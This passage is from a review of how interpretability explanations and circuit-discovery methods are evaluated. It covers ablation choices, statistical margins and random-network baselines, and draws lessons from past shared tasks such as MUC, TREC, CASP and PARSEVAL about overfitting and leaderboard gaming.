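The most serious objection is to how Q is measured. Geng and colleagues argue that resampling distorts the circuit's inputs, but they also use resampling to decide which circuit is better. Someone who trusted zero ablation could use it to measure Q instead, and might then conclude that resampling ranks circuits incorrectly. As in Cronbach and Meehl's example of the psychiatrist, the standard for judging the test may be no better than the test itself.

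Geng and colleagues reply that Q behaves as a measure of circuit quality should. The published IOI circuit has a Q of 99%, and the known InterpBench circuits score about as high. Q also falls as they replace more of a circuit's connections. For IOI, it averages 94.7% with 5% replaced, 66.2% with 20%, and 47.7% with 75%. They also limit their claim to behavior, because a circuit can give the same answers as the model without using the same mechanism.

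The high scores of the known circuits are weaker evidence than they look. InterpBench's strict training already penalizes any effect from swaps outside the circuit, so its known circuits should do well on a test that uses resampling. The networks weren't trained this way for zero ablation. The original study of the Greater-Than circuit also used resampling. These circuits would probably score lower if Q relied on zero ablation, but that wouldn't show they are wrong.

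The decline in Q as circuits lose more of their parts is better evidence, though the decline varies by task. On one InterpBench network, Q was still 90.2% after Geng and colleagues had replaced 75% of the circuit, compared with 97.3% for the original, so Q differed little between a correct circuit and a mostly random one. The published docstring circuit has a Q of only 34%, and circuits from three of the four automatic methods scored slightly higher on average. It is unclear whether the circuit, the test or both are poor, but the result fits Miller and colleagues' earlier finding that the docstring circuit does badly on stricter tests.

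Some of the evidence against zero ablation doesn't depend on Q. Geng and colleagues replaced half of the published Greater-Than circuit with random connections, and under zero ablation the altered circuit scored higher than the original in 26 of 30 cases. The altered circuit is very unlikely to be a better explanation, even though the published one may be imperfect.

So the defense is convincing for large differences in Q, but much less convincing for differences of a point or two. Even someone who rejects Q has to explain why two standard ablations rank so many of the same circuits in opposite orders. At least one of the rankings must be a poor guide to quality, unless the two ablations measure different qualities, as Miller and colleagues would argue.

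### Recovering a circuit and reproducing its behavior

MIB allows another check of agreement because it reports both how well a method recovers a known circuit (AUROC, higher is better) and how closely its circuits match the behavior of ordinary language models (CMD, lower is better).

| Method | AUROC on the network with a known IOI circuit | CMD on IOI in GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| EAP with mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 |
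| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 |

Plain EAP with mean ablation recovers the known circuit better than EAP-IG-inputs, but its CMD on GPT-2 is almost ten times as high. Exact edge patching, as noted earlier, shows an even sharper conflict. These results would be surprising if AUROC and CMD measured the same quality equally well in both settings.

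However, the two columns come from different models, and a method could work well on the small trained network and badly on GPT-2. As Mueller and colleagues point out, CMD also favors circuits found with counterfactual values, so EAP with mean ablation has a disadvantage on CMD that it doesn't have on AUROC.

The two scores would also differ on a single network, because AUROC treats every connection equally and faithfulness doesn't. Suppose a signal has to pass through ten connections in a row. A method that finds nine of them has recovered 90% of the circuit, but those nine don't work without the tenth. In the earlier example with two identical routes, a circuit with only one route contains half of the mechanism and works perfectly. Someone who wants to know which parts the network uses would prefer the nine connections, but the single route would be better as a small working copy of the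 behavior.

Computing CMD on the network with the known circuit would show how much of the disagreement comes from the change of model. Evaluators would first need to check that the known circuit's list of connections is complete. When Geng and colleagues converted InterpBench circuits into connections, one circuit that listed 30 connections needed 587 to behave as its designers intended. An AUROC based on the shorter list would count the other 557 as incorrect. Geng and colleagues left out InterpBench's IOI circuit because they couldn't work out how to convert it.

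### Reporting several measures

If no single score is reliable, researchers can report several. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, July 2026) takes this approach with CircuitKIT, a software library that includes thirteen methods for finding circuits. CircuitKIT reports six diagnostics, called pillars, and compares circuits with matched baselines. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues use several diagnostics because switching the ablation can reverse the ranking of methods, and a single score would not show how much the result depends on that choice.

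The library also stores every method's results in the same format, so a researcher can run the same diagnostics on circuits from different methods without writing new code. This removes some accidental differences between papers. By the developers' count, MIB supports two of the six diagnostics, and no other library in their comparison supports more than about two.

Extra checks are especially useful when a method optimizes faithfulness directly. Cronbach and Meehl make a similar point about coaching. If coaching raises pupils' test scores without improving their schoolwork, the test isn't a valid measure of intellectual ability. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, trained a reinforcement learning agent to remove connections from GPT-2 small, with a reward for small circuits that stay above a target level of faithfulness. Khadka warns that a circuit can score highly and still be an artifact of this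 reward, and therefore adds three checks:

- The circuit should contain the components that earlier researchers identified.
- Ablating the circuit should destroy the behavior.
- Random circuits of the same size should not be faithful.

On seven behaviors that the agent hadn't trained on, its circuits did well on all three checks. For the six behaviors with published components, the circuits contained 42 of the 44 known components. But these checks are easier to pass than they sound. The circuits had between 480 and 1,175 connections, and GPT-2 small has only 144 attention heads, so a circuit that size can include most of the heads, and the check doesn't penalize it for including extra components. Beating random circuits is also a low standard, because a circuit that misses part of the mechanism can still do it.

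Agreement between measures is informative only if the measures are different enough. Among the circuits from automatic methods on the language-model tasks, Geng and colleagues found 1,354 comparisons, or 8.5% of the total, in which the circuit with the lower Q scored better on KL divergence, logit difference and probability difference. They calculated all three from the same runs, so any distortion caused by the ablation affected all of them. Changing the ablation or the prompts, or checking against a known circuit, would be more informative than calculating another measure from the same runs.

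Using several measures may leave no overall winner. Suppose six diagnostics were independent and two methods were equally likely to win each one. The chance that the same method would win all six is 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 1/32, or about 3%. Real diagnostics overlap, so one method should win all six more often than that, but many pairs of methods would still have mixed results. Averaging the diagnostics would produce a single ranking, but someone has to choose the weights. The organizers can defend their choice more easily if they make it before they see the scores and say what they want the circuits for.

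## How much evidence is needed to say that one explanation beats another?

Any benchmark score is an estimate from a limited number of tests, so a small lead may be luck. A method that scores high might also score just as high on a network that has nothing to explain.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain whose activity appeared to predict the emotional content. It tested each of the many spots in the scan separately and did not correct for the number of tests. With a 5% threshold, 1,000 tests on pure noise would give about 50 false positives.

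Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) that interpretability has a similar problem. Researchers have obtained plausible explanations of networks with random weights using saliency maps (which highlight the parts of an input that seem to matter), probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit discovery. Sutter and colleagues found that causal abstraction can produce them too. Correcting for the number of tests removes some of these false discoveries. The harder cases are results that look strong compared with guessing but are no stronger than those from a random network.

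Méloux and colleagues propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would say which questions the explanation should answer, which explanations they considered and how they measured error, then test the result against a stated alternative. If the alternative is that the network's training made no difference, they can run the same method on B copies of the network with random weights and calculate

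p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 copies scores as high as the trained network, p is 1/21, or 0.048. With 100 copies, the lowest possible p is 0.0099.

They tried this on probes, using 100 random copies each time. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing at every layer of BERT, but at no layer were they statistically distinguishable from probes on the random copies. Probes for parts of speech passed this test only at the middle layers. A third probe predicted the coordinates of places from their names in a Pythia model. The input embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation, and passing them through random layers lowered this only to 38%. The last layers of the trained model did clearly better than the random ones, so training had added something, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

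Partly trained networks are useful alternatives alongside random ones, because they show when a result appears during training. In a comparison between two explanations, the alternative that matters is the rival explanation.

### Margins of error on a leaderboard

For a score that is a share of passed tests, such as interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n)

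where s is the score and n is the number of independent tests. MIB's multiple-choice test set has 50 questions. With one test per question, a score of 90% has a margin of 1.96 × √(0.09/50) = 0.083, or about 8 points. With 1,000 questions, close to the 1,188 in ARC Easy, the margin is about 2 points. Testing several counterfactuals per question would help somewhat, but less than adding new questions, because the results for one question tend to be alike.

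Many gaps on the leaderboard are smaller than this. In the BlackboxNLP shared task, for example, the new featurizers improved on distributed alignment search (DAS) by at most four points on multiple-choice questions. Averaging over layers doesn't shrink the margin of error much, since every layer is tested on the same questions.

Comparing the two methods' separate margins is crude, though, because both methods face the same tests. Suppose method A passes 900 of 1,000 tests and method B passes 880. If they had taken different tests, the margin on the difference would be 2.7 points, so a 2-point lead could easily be luck. Now suppose they took the same tests, and both passed the same 870 and failed the same 90. Their results differ on only 40 tests, of which A passed 30 and B passed 10. If the methods were equally good, each of the 40 would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven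 would happen about 0.2% of the time. The paired margin is 1.2 points, so the same lead is now fairly convincing.

Even with pairing, a very small test set can detect only large differences. If A passes five questions that B fails, and B passes none that A fails, the probability of a split at least that uneven arising by chance is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6%. With six such questions, it falls to 3%. On a 50-question test, one method therefore has to lead by at least six questions, or 12 percentage points, for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level.

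Paired tests require each entry's result on every item. Organizers have these results, but a table of averages doesn't show them. Testing many pairs also produces false positives. Ten equally good entries make 45 pairs, and at a 5% threshold about two of those pairs would appear to differ by chance.

The formula doesn't apply to the circuit-model distance (CMD), which isn't a share of passed tests. Organizers could instead draw a new sample of prompts from the test set, with repeats allowed, and recalculate both methods' CMDs on it. Doing this thousands of times would show how often EAP-IG-inputs keeps its narrow lead over plain EAP. The result would indicate whether the lead is likely to hold on new prompts of the same kind, but not whether it extends to new tasks.

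### Tests against random circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) introduces formal tests for circuits. The sufficiency test checks whether a circuit is more faithful than random circuits, and the necessity test checks whether removing it does more damage than removing a random one. A stricter test of equivalence counts how often the circuit outperforms the full model on individual inputs, which should be about half the time if the two are equivalent.

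Researchers applied the tests to six circuits from earlier work. The circuits that had been deliberately built into a network met the criteria, while those discovered in trained transformers met them to varying degrees. This was an early sign that researchers were using the word "circuit" for claims of quite different strength.

How much it means to beat random circuits depends on how those circuits are drawn. A random set of attention heads might come mostly from layers that have little to do with the task, which makes it easy to beat. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) therefore adds controls drawn from the same layers as the heads under study. In DistilGPT2, a smaller version of GPT-2, ablating the heads under study had a larger effect on held-out examples than ablating either the random controls or the layer-matched ones (p = 0.001 in both cases, about the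 lowest value that 1,000 draws allow).

### Stopping at any time

These calculations all assume that researchers decide the number of tests in advance. But researchers often check the results as they come in and stop when one explanation's lead looks convincing. Checking five times at even intervals, and stopping at the first significant result, raises the chance of a false positive from 5% to about 14%.

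*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) gives confidence intervals that remain valid however often the evaluator checks the results. The evaluator states which inputs and interventions the claim covers and uses a score between 0 and 1. For a sample size n fixed in advance, the margin is √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)), where δ is the accepted chance of error, here 0.05. To allow stopping at any time, Asiaee divides that 5% among all possible stopping points, giving the nth one a share of 6δ/(π²n²). These shares add up to exactly δ, so the chance that the interval is ever wrong is at most 5%, though the margin is wider than with a fixed sample size.

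| Number of tests | Usual margin at a score of 90% | Asiaee's margin, fixed sample | Asiaee's margin, stop at any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8.3 points | 19.2 | 34.7 |
| 1,000 | 1.9 | 4.3 | 9.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 3.4 |

The margins in the last two columns are wide partly because they allow for the most variable scores possible. A second version, based on betting, adapts to the scores that the evaluator sees. Suppose we want to rule out that an explanation is right only 80% of the time. We start with $1 and multiply it by 1.1 after each correct prediction and by 0.6 after each wrong one. If the true rate were 80%, this would be a fair game, since 0.8 × 1.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 1, and the chance of ever reaching $20 would be at most 1 in 20. If we reach $20, we can rule out 80%. With an explanation that is always right, we reach $20 after 32 tests, whereas we would need 183 tests using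 the stop-at-any-time margin in the table. Asiaee adjusts the bets as the scores come in, and reports that betting cut the number of tests needed by a factor of 10 to 30.

The framework also lets evaluators look for failures without biasing the score. Suppose an explanation fails on 2% of ordinary interventions and 40% of an unusual kind that makes up a tenth of the total. Its true error rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 40% = 5.8%. An evaluator who notices the failures and makes half of the tests unusual would see an error rate of 21%. Giving each unusual test a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and each ordinary one a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 brings the estimate back to 5.8%. The evaluator also collects many more examples of failures this way.

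Asiaee tested IOI circuits in GPT-2 small and networks that read handwritten digits, certifying some high scores and finding that some apparent differences between methods weren't statistically supported. The certificate covers only the stated interventions. Swapping each variable with 10% probability is a much milder test than swapping each with 50% probability, and an explanation could pass one and fail the other. Scores also have to stay between 0 and 1, so a circuit that outperforms the full network gets the same score as one that matches it.

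### When the analysis is the main source of uncertainty

Margins of error usually reflect only the choice of test items. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) looked for IOI circuits in GPT-2 small under 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published code. The settings included the ablation, the metric, the prompt wording and the random seed used to select the prompts. About half of the combinations (7,561) produced a circuit. A fixed rule then turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers contribute most and how many components are involved.

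Two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement placed the behavior in early layers, and the second most common placed it in late layers. Holding the metric constant lowered the disagreement by 13.8 percentage points, while holding the seed constant lowered it by only 0.1 points. A margin of error based on the choice of prompts would therefore have left out nearly all of this uncertainty.

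The 73.2% partly reflects circuit size, which is part of the statement and depends strongly on the settings. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, and only on whether they pointed to early, middle or late layers, they disagreed 27.1% of the time. Random circuits disagreed 38.2% of the time. If Miller and colleagues are right that different ablations pose different tasks, some of the remaining disagreement isn't error either. Still, two careful analysts studying the same behavior in the same model could easily have published opposite conclusions about where it happens.

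Prose explanations of the same feature can vary between runs with identical settings. In an example from *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), a pipeline described one sparse-autoencoder feature five times. The descriptions' simulation scores, which measure how well a description predicts the feature's activations, ranged from −0.47 to 0.53. The description with the highest simulation score had the lowest score on a detection test, and the one with the lowest simulation score tied for the highest detection score. This feature was chosen to illustrate instability, so it may be an extreme case, but the result of a comparison based on one description per feature could depend on which description the pipeline happened to produce.

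### Where an explanation holds and where it fails

Even a precisely measured average IIA of 80% could mean either that an explanation is roughly right on all inputs or that it is perfect on most and useless on the rest.

In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) separate the inputs where an explanation holds from those where it fails. In their simplest example, they fine-tuned GPT-2 small to compute "(A and B) or C", where A, B and C are each true half the time. They then tested the hypothesis that one place in layer 7 stores the final answer. Its IIA was about 78%, which is too high to be an accident but not high enough to accept the hypothesis.

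To find out why, they connected two inputs if swapping the stored value between them had the predicted effect in both directions. They then searched for a large group of inputs in which at least 98% of the pairs were connected. For most inputs in that group, "A and B" was false, so the answer was C. The place in layer 7 apparently stored C rather than the answer.

Arithmetic supports this reading. If the place stores only C, a swap always works when C is true in the counterfactual input. When C is false there, the swap works only if "A and B" has the same value in both inputs, which happens with probability (3/4)² + (1/4)² = 5/8. The expected IIA is therefore 1/2 + 1/2 × 5/8 = 81%, close to the measured 78%.

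Li and colleagues next added "A and B" to the hypothesis as a separate variable, and used DAS to find a place that stored it almost perfectly. Repeating the procedure led them to A as a further step, so they had used a middling score to reach a better explanation.

A high score within a group can be misleading. When "A and B" is true, the answer is always true, so every swap inside that group has the predicted effect whatever the place stores. There is also a risk of false positives, because almost any wrong explanation is right about some set of inputs. Li and colleagues guard against this by training a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to. Anyone comparing explanations this way should also report how large the groups are, since being right about 75% of inputs differs greatly from being right about 5%.

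Circuits have the same problem. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) deliberately mixed two tasks in one dataset and searched for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B. The tasks were addition and entity binding, in which the model is given a description of which object is in which box and must output what one box contains.

| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
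|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| An equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit from the mixture is mostly the other two circuits combined, even though it looks like the best of the three. Of its connections, 15% are shared with only the addition circuit, 55% with only the entity-binding circuit, 28% with both and 2% with neither. High faithfulness on a dataset is therefore no evidence that the network handles the whole dataset in one way.

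Rai and colleagues then asked whether this also happens within a single task. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, such as IOI with three people instead of two, and tested whether a circuit found on one variant worked on another. They counted a failure only if the loss of faithfulness exceeded the noise estimated by resampling the test items. Both circuits transferred in 43 of the 136 pairs of variants, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. In one Qwen model, a circuit for recalling the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that task and 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object.

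Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so these totals mostly describe that task. All nine pairs for completing repeated sequences transferred both ways, which fits Bayat Makou and colleagues' finding that circuits for common and rare words are largely interchangeable. For IOI, though, only 3 of 21 pairs transferred both ways. The ranking of two methods on one IOI template could well reverse on another, and a benchmark that reports only the average over templates wouldn't reveal it.

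### The BlackboxNLP 2026 reproducibility track

For its October 2026 workshop in Budapest, BlackboxNLP added a special track for short papers that re-examine established interpretability results. BlackboxNLP's *Call for Papers* (2026) cited the findings on random networks and asked for effect sizes, tests on other datasets and models, and controls such as random baselines. In a related Reproducibility Challenge, BlackboxNLP (2026) invited participants to strengthen weak baselines, find out which parts of a method produce its gains, and try other metrics, and said that negative results were welcome.

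One submission, *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026), re-examined a well-known claim about planning. In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses a rhyme before it starts writing the line. Features for possible rhyme words were active at the line break, and replacing them there changed how the line ended. When the researchers injected a new word's feature in 25 poems, the line ended with that word 70% of the time. Jacopin tried similar interventions on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters.

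As in the original, the intervention worked at only one position, but that position was next to the rhyme word rather than at the line break. Random features also had their largest effect there, so the position provides little evidence about planning. But their effects were far smaller than the chosen feature's. In Gemma 2 2B, the chosen feature gave its word a probability of 0.48, while no random feature raised the probability of its own top word above 0.000004.

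Effect sizes also changed how the results could be interpreted. In one Qwen model, the intervention made the target word 33,860 times more likely, but its probability was still under 1%, too low to affect what the model normally writes.

In another experiment, Jacopin intervened at the line break and let Gemma write the whole line. The number of lines ending in the new rhyme rose from 21 to 38 out of 720, which is nominally significant (p = 0.03). But the injected word had become the first word of 703 lines, and the increase came from lines that repeated it at the end, which the metric counted as successes. Among lines that didn't contain the injected word, the count fell from 17 to 0.

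Reviewers of the first version asked how small an effect it could have detected. With 20 lines per condition, it couldn't have distinguished an effect of less than about 40% from none. Jacopin repeated the experiment with 8,640 lines and added a test that doesn't depend on finding the right features. This test replaced Gemma's entire internal state at the line break with the state from a poem with a different rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement (p = 0.12). The test could have detected a rate of 1.4%. Jacopin withdrew the earlier conclusion that these models improvise their rhymes, and now says only that the tests found no plan at the line break. Claude 3.5 Haiku is much larger than any of the four models, so it may still plan its rhymes as the Anthropic researchers described.

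## What does the history of shared tasks teach about overfitting and comparison?

BlackboxNLP's competition followed a format that other fields have used for decades, which researchers often call the common task framework. The organizers publish a task with training data, choose one metric, and withhold the test answers. The framework's history includes attempts to score rival theories that had no common format, and plenty of evidence about how competitors overfit.

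### Three contests and their hidden answers

The Message Understanding Conferences (MUC) began in 1987, when a US Navy research center wanted to assess programs that extract facts from military messages. Grishman and Sundheim recount in *Message Understanding Conference-6* (1996) that at the first meeting each group recorded the facts in its own format and there was no formal evaluation. From the second meeting on, every program filled in the same template, with slots for details such as the type of event, the agent and the time. The organizers scored the filled slots by recall and precision. Participants saw the test messages only shortly before the conference and had to run their programs on them without making changes.

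MUC largely shaped research on information extraction, and its tasks grew more complex over time. By 1993 one task required 11 templates with a total of 47 slots and had more than 40 pages of documentation. The best program reached 57% recall and 64% precision. Most teams spent six months adapting their programs to that year's tasks, and the organizers worried that much of this work was useless for any other task and that the programs relied on shallow pattern matching. For the 1995 conference they therefore simplified the main task and announced its subject only four weeks before releasing the test data. They also added a separate task of finding names in text. Most programs scored above 90% on both measures in the names task, and Grishman and Sundheim saw little point in repeating it under the same rules.

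The MUC organizers also tried to score intermediate steps of understanding, much as interpretability benchmarks do. They planned to test whether programs could identify the right sense of each word, the grammatical relations in each sentence, and which phrases refer to the same thing. When volunteers tried to write answer keys, they found the dictionary's word senses too fine to apply consistently, and nearly every new grammatical construction led to a dispute. Only the task of matching references survived. The organizers recognized that future programs might understand language without these steps, which would make the tests a distraction. MIB's test of where a model stores the carry in addition has a similar risk, since the model may not add that way.

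The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has run since 1992, tests search engines. Participants run new queries on a large collection of documents and submit ranked lists of results. Nobody can read the whole collection, so the organizers pool the top results from the entries, often 100 from each, and assessors judge only those. The answer key therefore doesn't exist until the teams have submitted. Search effectiveness roughly doubled in TREC's first six years. However, pooling treats any document that no entry ranked highly as irrelevant, so a later search engine can lose points for finding relevant documents that earlier ones missed. An answer key built from the circuits that existing interpretability methods agree on would have the same bias.

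CASP, a contest to predict the shapes of proteins, has taken place every two years since 1994. Laboratories supply the sequences of proteins whose shapes they have measured but not published, or are about to measure, and teams submit predictions before the shapes become public. The main score averages the percentages of a protein's amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4, and the organizers considered the problem largely solved for single proteins.

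CASP's results were convincing because an independent experiment supplied the answers. No experiment will later reveal the correct circuit in GPT-2, so interpretability researchers can reproduce CASP's design only by building a network with a known circuit and withholding that circuit until all entries are submitted.

### Reducing rival grammars to brackets

Around 1990, researchers who wrote computer grammars of English faced nearly the same problem that interpretability researchers face now. A parser divides a sentence into nested phrases, but linguists disagree about which phrases a sentence contains. *A Procedure for Quantitatively Comparing the Syntactic Coverage of English Grammars* (Black, Abney and colleagues, 1991) compared nine grammars. When each grammarian supplied an ideal analysis of three sample sentences, all nine agreed on only six phrases, among them "very serious" and "with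 Gore Court".

Their procedure, which became known as PARSEVAL, removes many of the features that grammars treat differently:

1. Delete auxiliary verbs, "not", the "to" before an infinitive, possessive endings, punctuation, and the invisible placeholders that some grammars use.
2. Delete any brackets that enclose a single word, a single phrase or nothing.
3. Redraw the brackets in three disputed constructions according to an agreed rule.
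4. Ignore the names of the phrases, and compare the remaining brackets with a standard analysis.

For example, the standard analysis of "The prospect of cutting back spending" has four phrases: the whole expression, "The prospect", "of cutting back spending" and "cutting back spending". A second analysis has five phrases, three of which match, so its recall is 3/4 and its precision is 3/5. One of the two unmatched phrases, "prospect of cutting back spending", overlaps "The prospect" without either containing the other, which counts as a crossing error.

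Black and colleagues tried the procedure on 14 sentences before adding the third step. The grammars' average recall was 94%, which is remarkable given their disagreement on the sample sentences. However, this trial scored the grammars against their own majority analysis, so a fairly high score was likely. Later tests used a hand-made analysis from the University of Pennsylvania as the standard.

To reach agreement, PARSEVAL ignored some differences between parses. Its first step removed "not", so "is not in here" and "is in here" became the same sentence. A parser could also mistake a noun phrase for a verb phrase without losing any points, although later users of PARSEVAL restored the phrase labels to the scoring.

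PARSEVAL became the most widely used way to evaluate parsers, but by 1999 critics had found several faults in it, which Carroll, Minnen and Briscoe collect in *Corpus Annotation for Parser Evaluation*. One is that a serious error may barely affect the score. Suppose that in "saw the man with a telescope" the man has the telescope. The standard analysis then includes the phrase "the man with a telescope". A parser that wrongly takes the telescope to be the instrument of seeing omits that phrase but finds the other four and adds none, so it has 80% recall, 100% precision and no crossing errors.

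PARSEVAL also lowered a parser's precision score when it found real structure that the human annotators had not marked, so the parser's developers had to simplify its output before testing it. PARSEVAL could not evaluate grammars that link pairs of words instead of grouping words into phrases. Carroll and colleagues conclude that PARSEVAL was objective but its results weren't reliable.

They proposed to score grammatical relations instead, such as the fact that "proprietor" is the subject of "dies". The relations form a hierarchy, and for some of them a parser that can't determine the exact relation can get credit for a more general one, such as "modifier". Two annotators agreed about 95% of the time on 500 sentences. Developers could also use the scores to see where a parser was weak. The parser they tested had an F-score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 86% for subjects and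 53% for second objects, as in "gave Mary *an apple*".

Like PARSEVAL, MIB puts different formats on one scale, in its case by converting every circuit into connections. This puts methods that select whole components at a disadvantage, as PARSEVAL did to parsers with detailed output. A hierarchy like Carroll and colleagues' could help with circuits whose mechanism is known. The answer key could list each connection, the head it comes from and that head's layer, and a method could earn credit at whichever level it reports.

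### One metric for several kinds of meaning graph

*MRP 2019* (Oepen, Abend and colleagues, 2019) describes the 2019 shared task of CoNLL, a conference on computational language learning, which kept the rival formats and standardized only the scoring. Teams built parsers that turn a sentence into a graph of its meaning, in five frameworks that differ formally and linguistically. In DM, for instance, the graph links the words of the sentence to one another, while AMR (Abstract Meaning Representation) doesn't record which words its nodes come from.

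The shared metric breaks every graph into small pieces, such as the label of a node, the words it refers to, or an edge between two nodes. It then pairs the parser's nodes with those in the answer key so that as many pieces as possible match. If a framework lacks one kind of piece, the metric counts none of that kind. If the answer key has 20 pieces and the parser returns 18, of which 15 match, the F-score is 2 × 15/(20 + 18) = 0.79.

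The shared metric avoids much of the damage that PARSEVAL did, because it compares AMR graphs only with AMR answers and DM graphs only with DM answers. For the same reason, it can't show whether AMR or DM describes meaning better. A parser may score higher on DM than on AMR just because DM is easier to parse. The choice of metric still affected the ranking within a framework. One team's parser came first on DM by DM's own metric and third by the shared one.

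The task was fairly successful at encouraging general methods. Eighteen teams took part. *ÚFAL MRPipe at MRP 2019* (2019) presents a single neural network design for all five frameworks, with no rules specific to any of them. It would have come third if the team hadn't used an outdated version of the test files. The organizers repeated the task the next year, again with five frameworks in a uniform graph format, and added data in a second language for four of them (Oepen, Abend and colleagues, *MRP 2020*, 2020).

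Interpretability could copy this design only where each kind of explanation has its own known correct answers. InterpBench comes closest because its designers know both the program each model runs and the components that carry it out, neither of which researchers know for GPT-2.

### Tuning to a reused test set

People use "overfitting" for at least three problems in shared tasks. Competitors may tune their entries to the particular items in a test set. A field may concentrate on a few tasks and neglect the rest. Competitors may also find ways to raise a score without improving the quality it is meant to measure. The evidence and remedies differ for each problem.

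The best-known evidence about reused test sets comes from image recognition. Researchers had tuned models on two collections of labeled photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, for almost ten years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for both, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy on the new test sets was 3 to 15 percentage points lower for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points lower for ImageNet.

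| Test | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% |
| ImageNet | NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% |

Recht and colleagues argue that overfitting probably doesn't explain these drops. They divide the drop into three parts: adaptation to the old test items, a difference in difficulty between the old and new images, and chance. Chance is too small to explain it, since 10,000 images give a margin of about one percentage point. If adaptation were the cause, the newest models should have lost the most, because researchers had tuned them after years of feedback from the same images, but their lead grew. On CIFAR-10, the better model in the table was 4.9 points ahead on the old test and 10.3 points ahead on the new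 one. The new images were apparently a little harder, since Recht and colleagues could recover the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by selecting only the easiest candidates.

The broad ranking of models was therefore sound, but small leads were not. PNASNet's lead of 0.4 points over NASNet vanished.

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning contests, allows a cleaner test. It scores entries on a public part of the test set during a contest and on a private part at the end. It usually splits the two at random, so neither should be harder. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 contests and found little overfitting, even in contests with up to 35,000 submissions. Overfitting was more common among the top entries, but the effect was typically under one percentage point.

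The exceptions matter more for interpretability. Of the five contests with the largest gaps, one had a flawed split, three had a public or private test set of 90 to 209 examples, and one had data from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum to guard against this kind of overfitting. MIB's private test sets have between 50 and 1,188 examples.

Suppose a team submits 22 equally good methods, each with a 90% chance of answering any given question correctly, and their errors are independent. The best of the 22 will score about 97% on average on a 50-question test, and just under 92% on a 1,000-question test. In reality, successive versions of one method make many of the same errors, so their best score would be inflated less.

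Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, estimate how much such similarity helps. In their main scenarios, choosing the best of 27 related models requires the same correction as choosing the best of 5 to 19 independent ones. They also warn that when a leaderboard gives several tests equal weight, the smallest test contributes most of the random error. In one family of models, a mathematics test supplied 8.6% of the questions and about 91% of the variance in the average. If a leaderboard averaged MIB's 50-question and 1,188-question tests, and answers varied equally on both, the smaller test would contribute 1,188/1,238, or 96%, of the variance.

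### Narrowing a field to a few tasks

New test items from the same source can't reveal whether researchers have concentrated on too few tasks. For example, researchers released GLUE, a collection of nine English-language tasks, in 2018. Within about a year, the best models had passed its estimated human score of 87.1, although they still made errors that few people would. GLUE's creators responded with a harder collection, SuperGLUE, and models passed the human score there in early 2021. The models had improved, but scores above the human one no longer distinguished good models from better ones or showed what they still couldn't do.

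Interpretability has relied even more heavily on indirect object identification (IOI). Researchers found the 26-head circuit by studying this task, and have since used the task to test circuit metrics, alignment maps, statistical certificates and measures of whether two models share a mechanism. Sharing a task makes the results easy to compare. But Rai and colleagues found that circuits often fail to transfer even between variants of IOI, so success on one template is weak evidence of success on other tasks.

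Private IOI sentences with new names and objects protect against memorizing the old ones, but they don't show whether a method works on science questions or on a behavior nobody has studied yet. To test that, organizers have to change the task, as MUC did when it moved from naval messages to terrorism reports and then to business news.

### Raising the score without improving the method

Some metrics reward useless entries. For example, one simple test of a grammar is the share of sentences for which it finds at least one analysis, so a grammar that accepts any string of words gets 100%.

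Companies can game large AI leaderboards in subtler ways. On Chatbot Arena, visitors enter a prompt and vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, and the votes determine each model's score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few companies could test many versions in private and publish only the best. Meta had 27 private versions on the site shortly before it released Llama 4.

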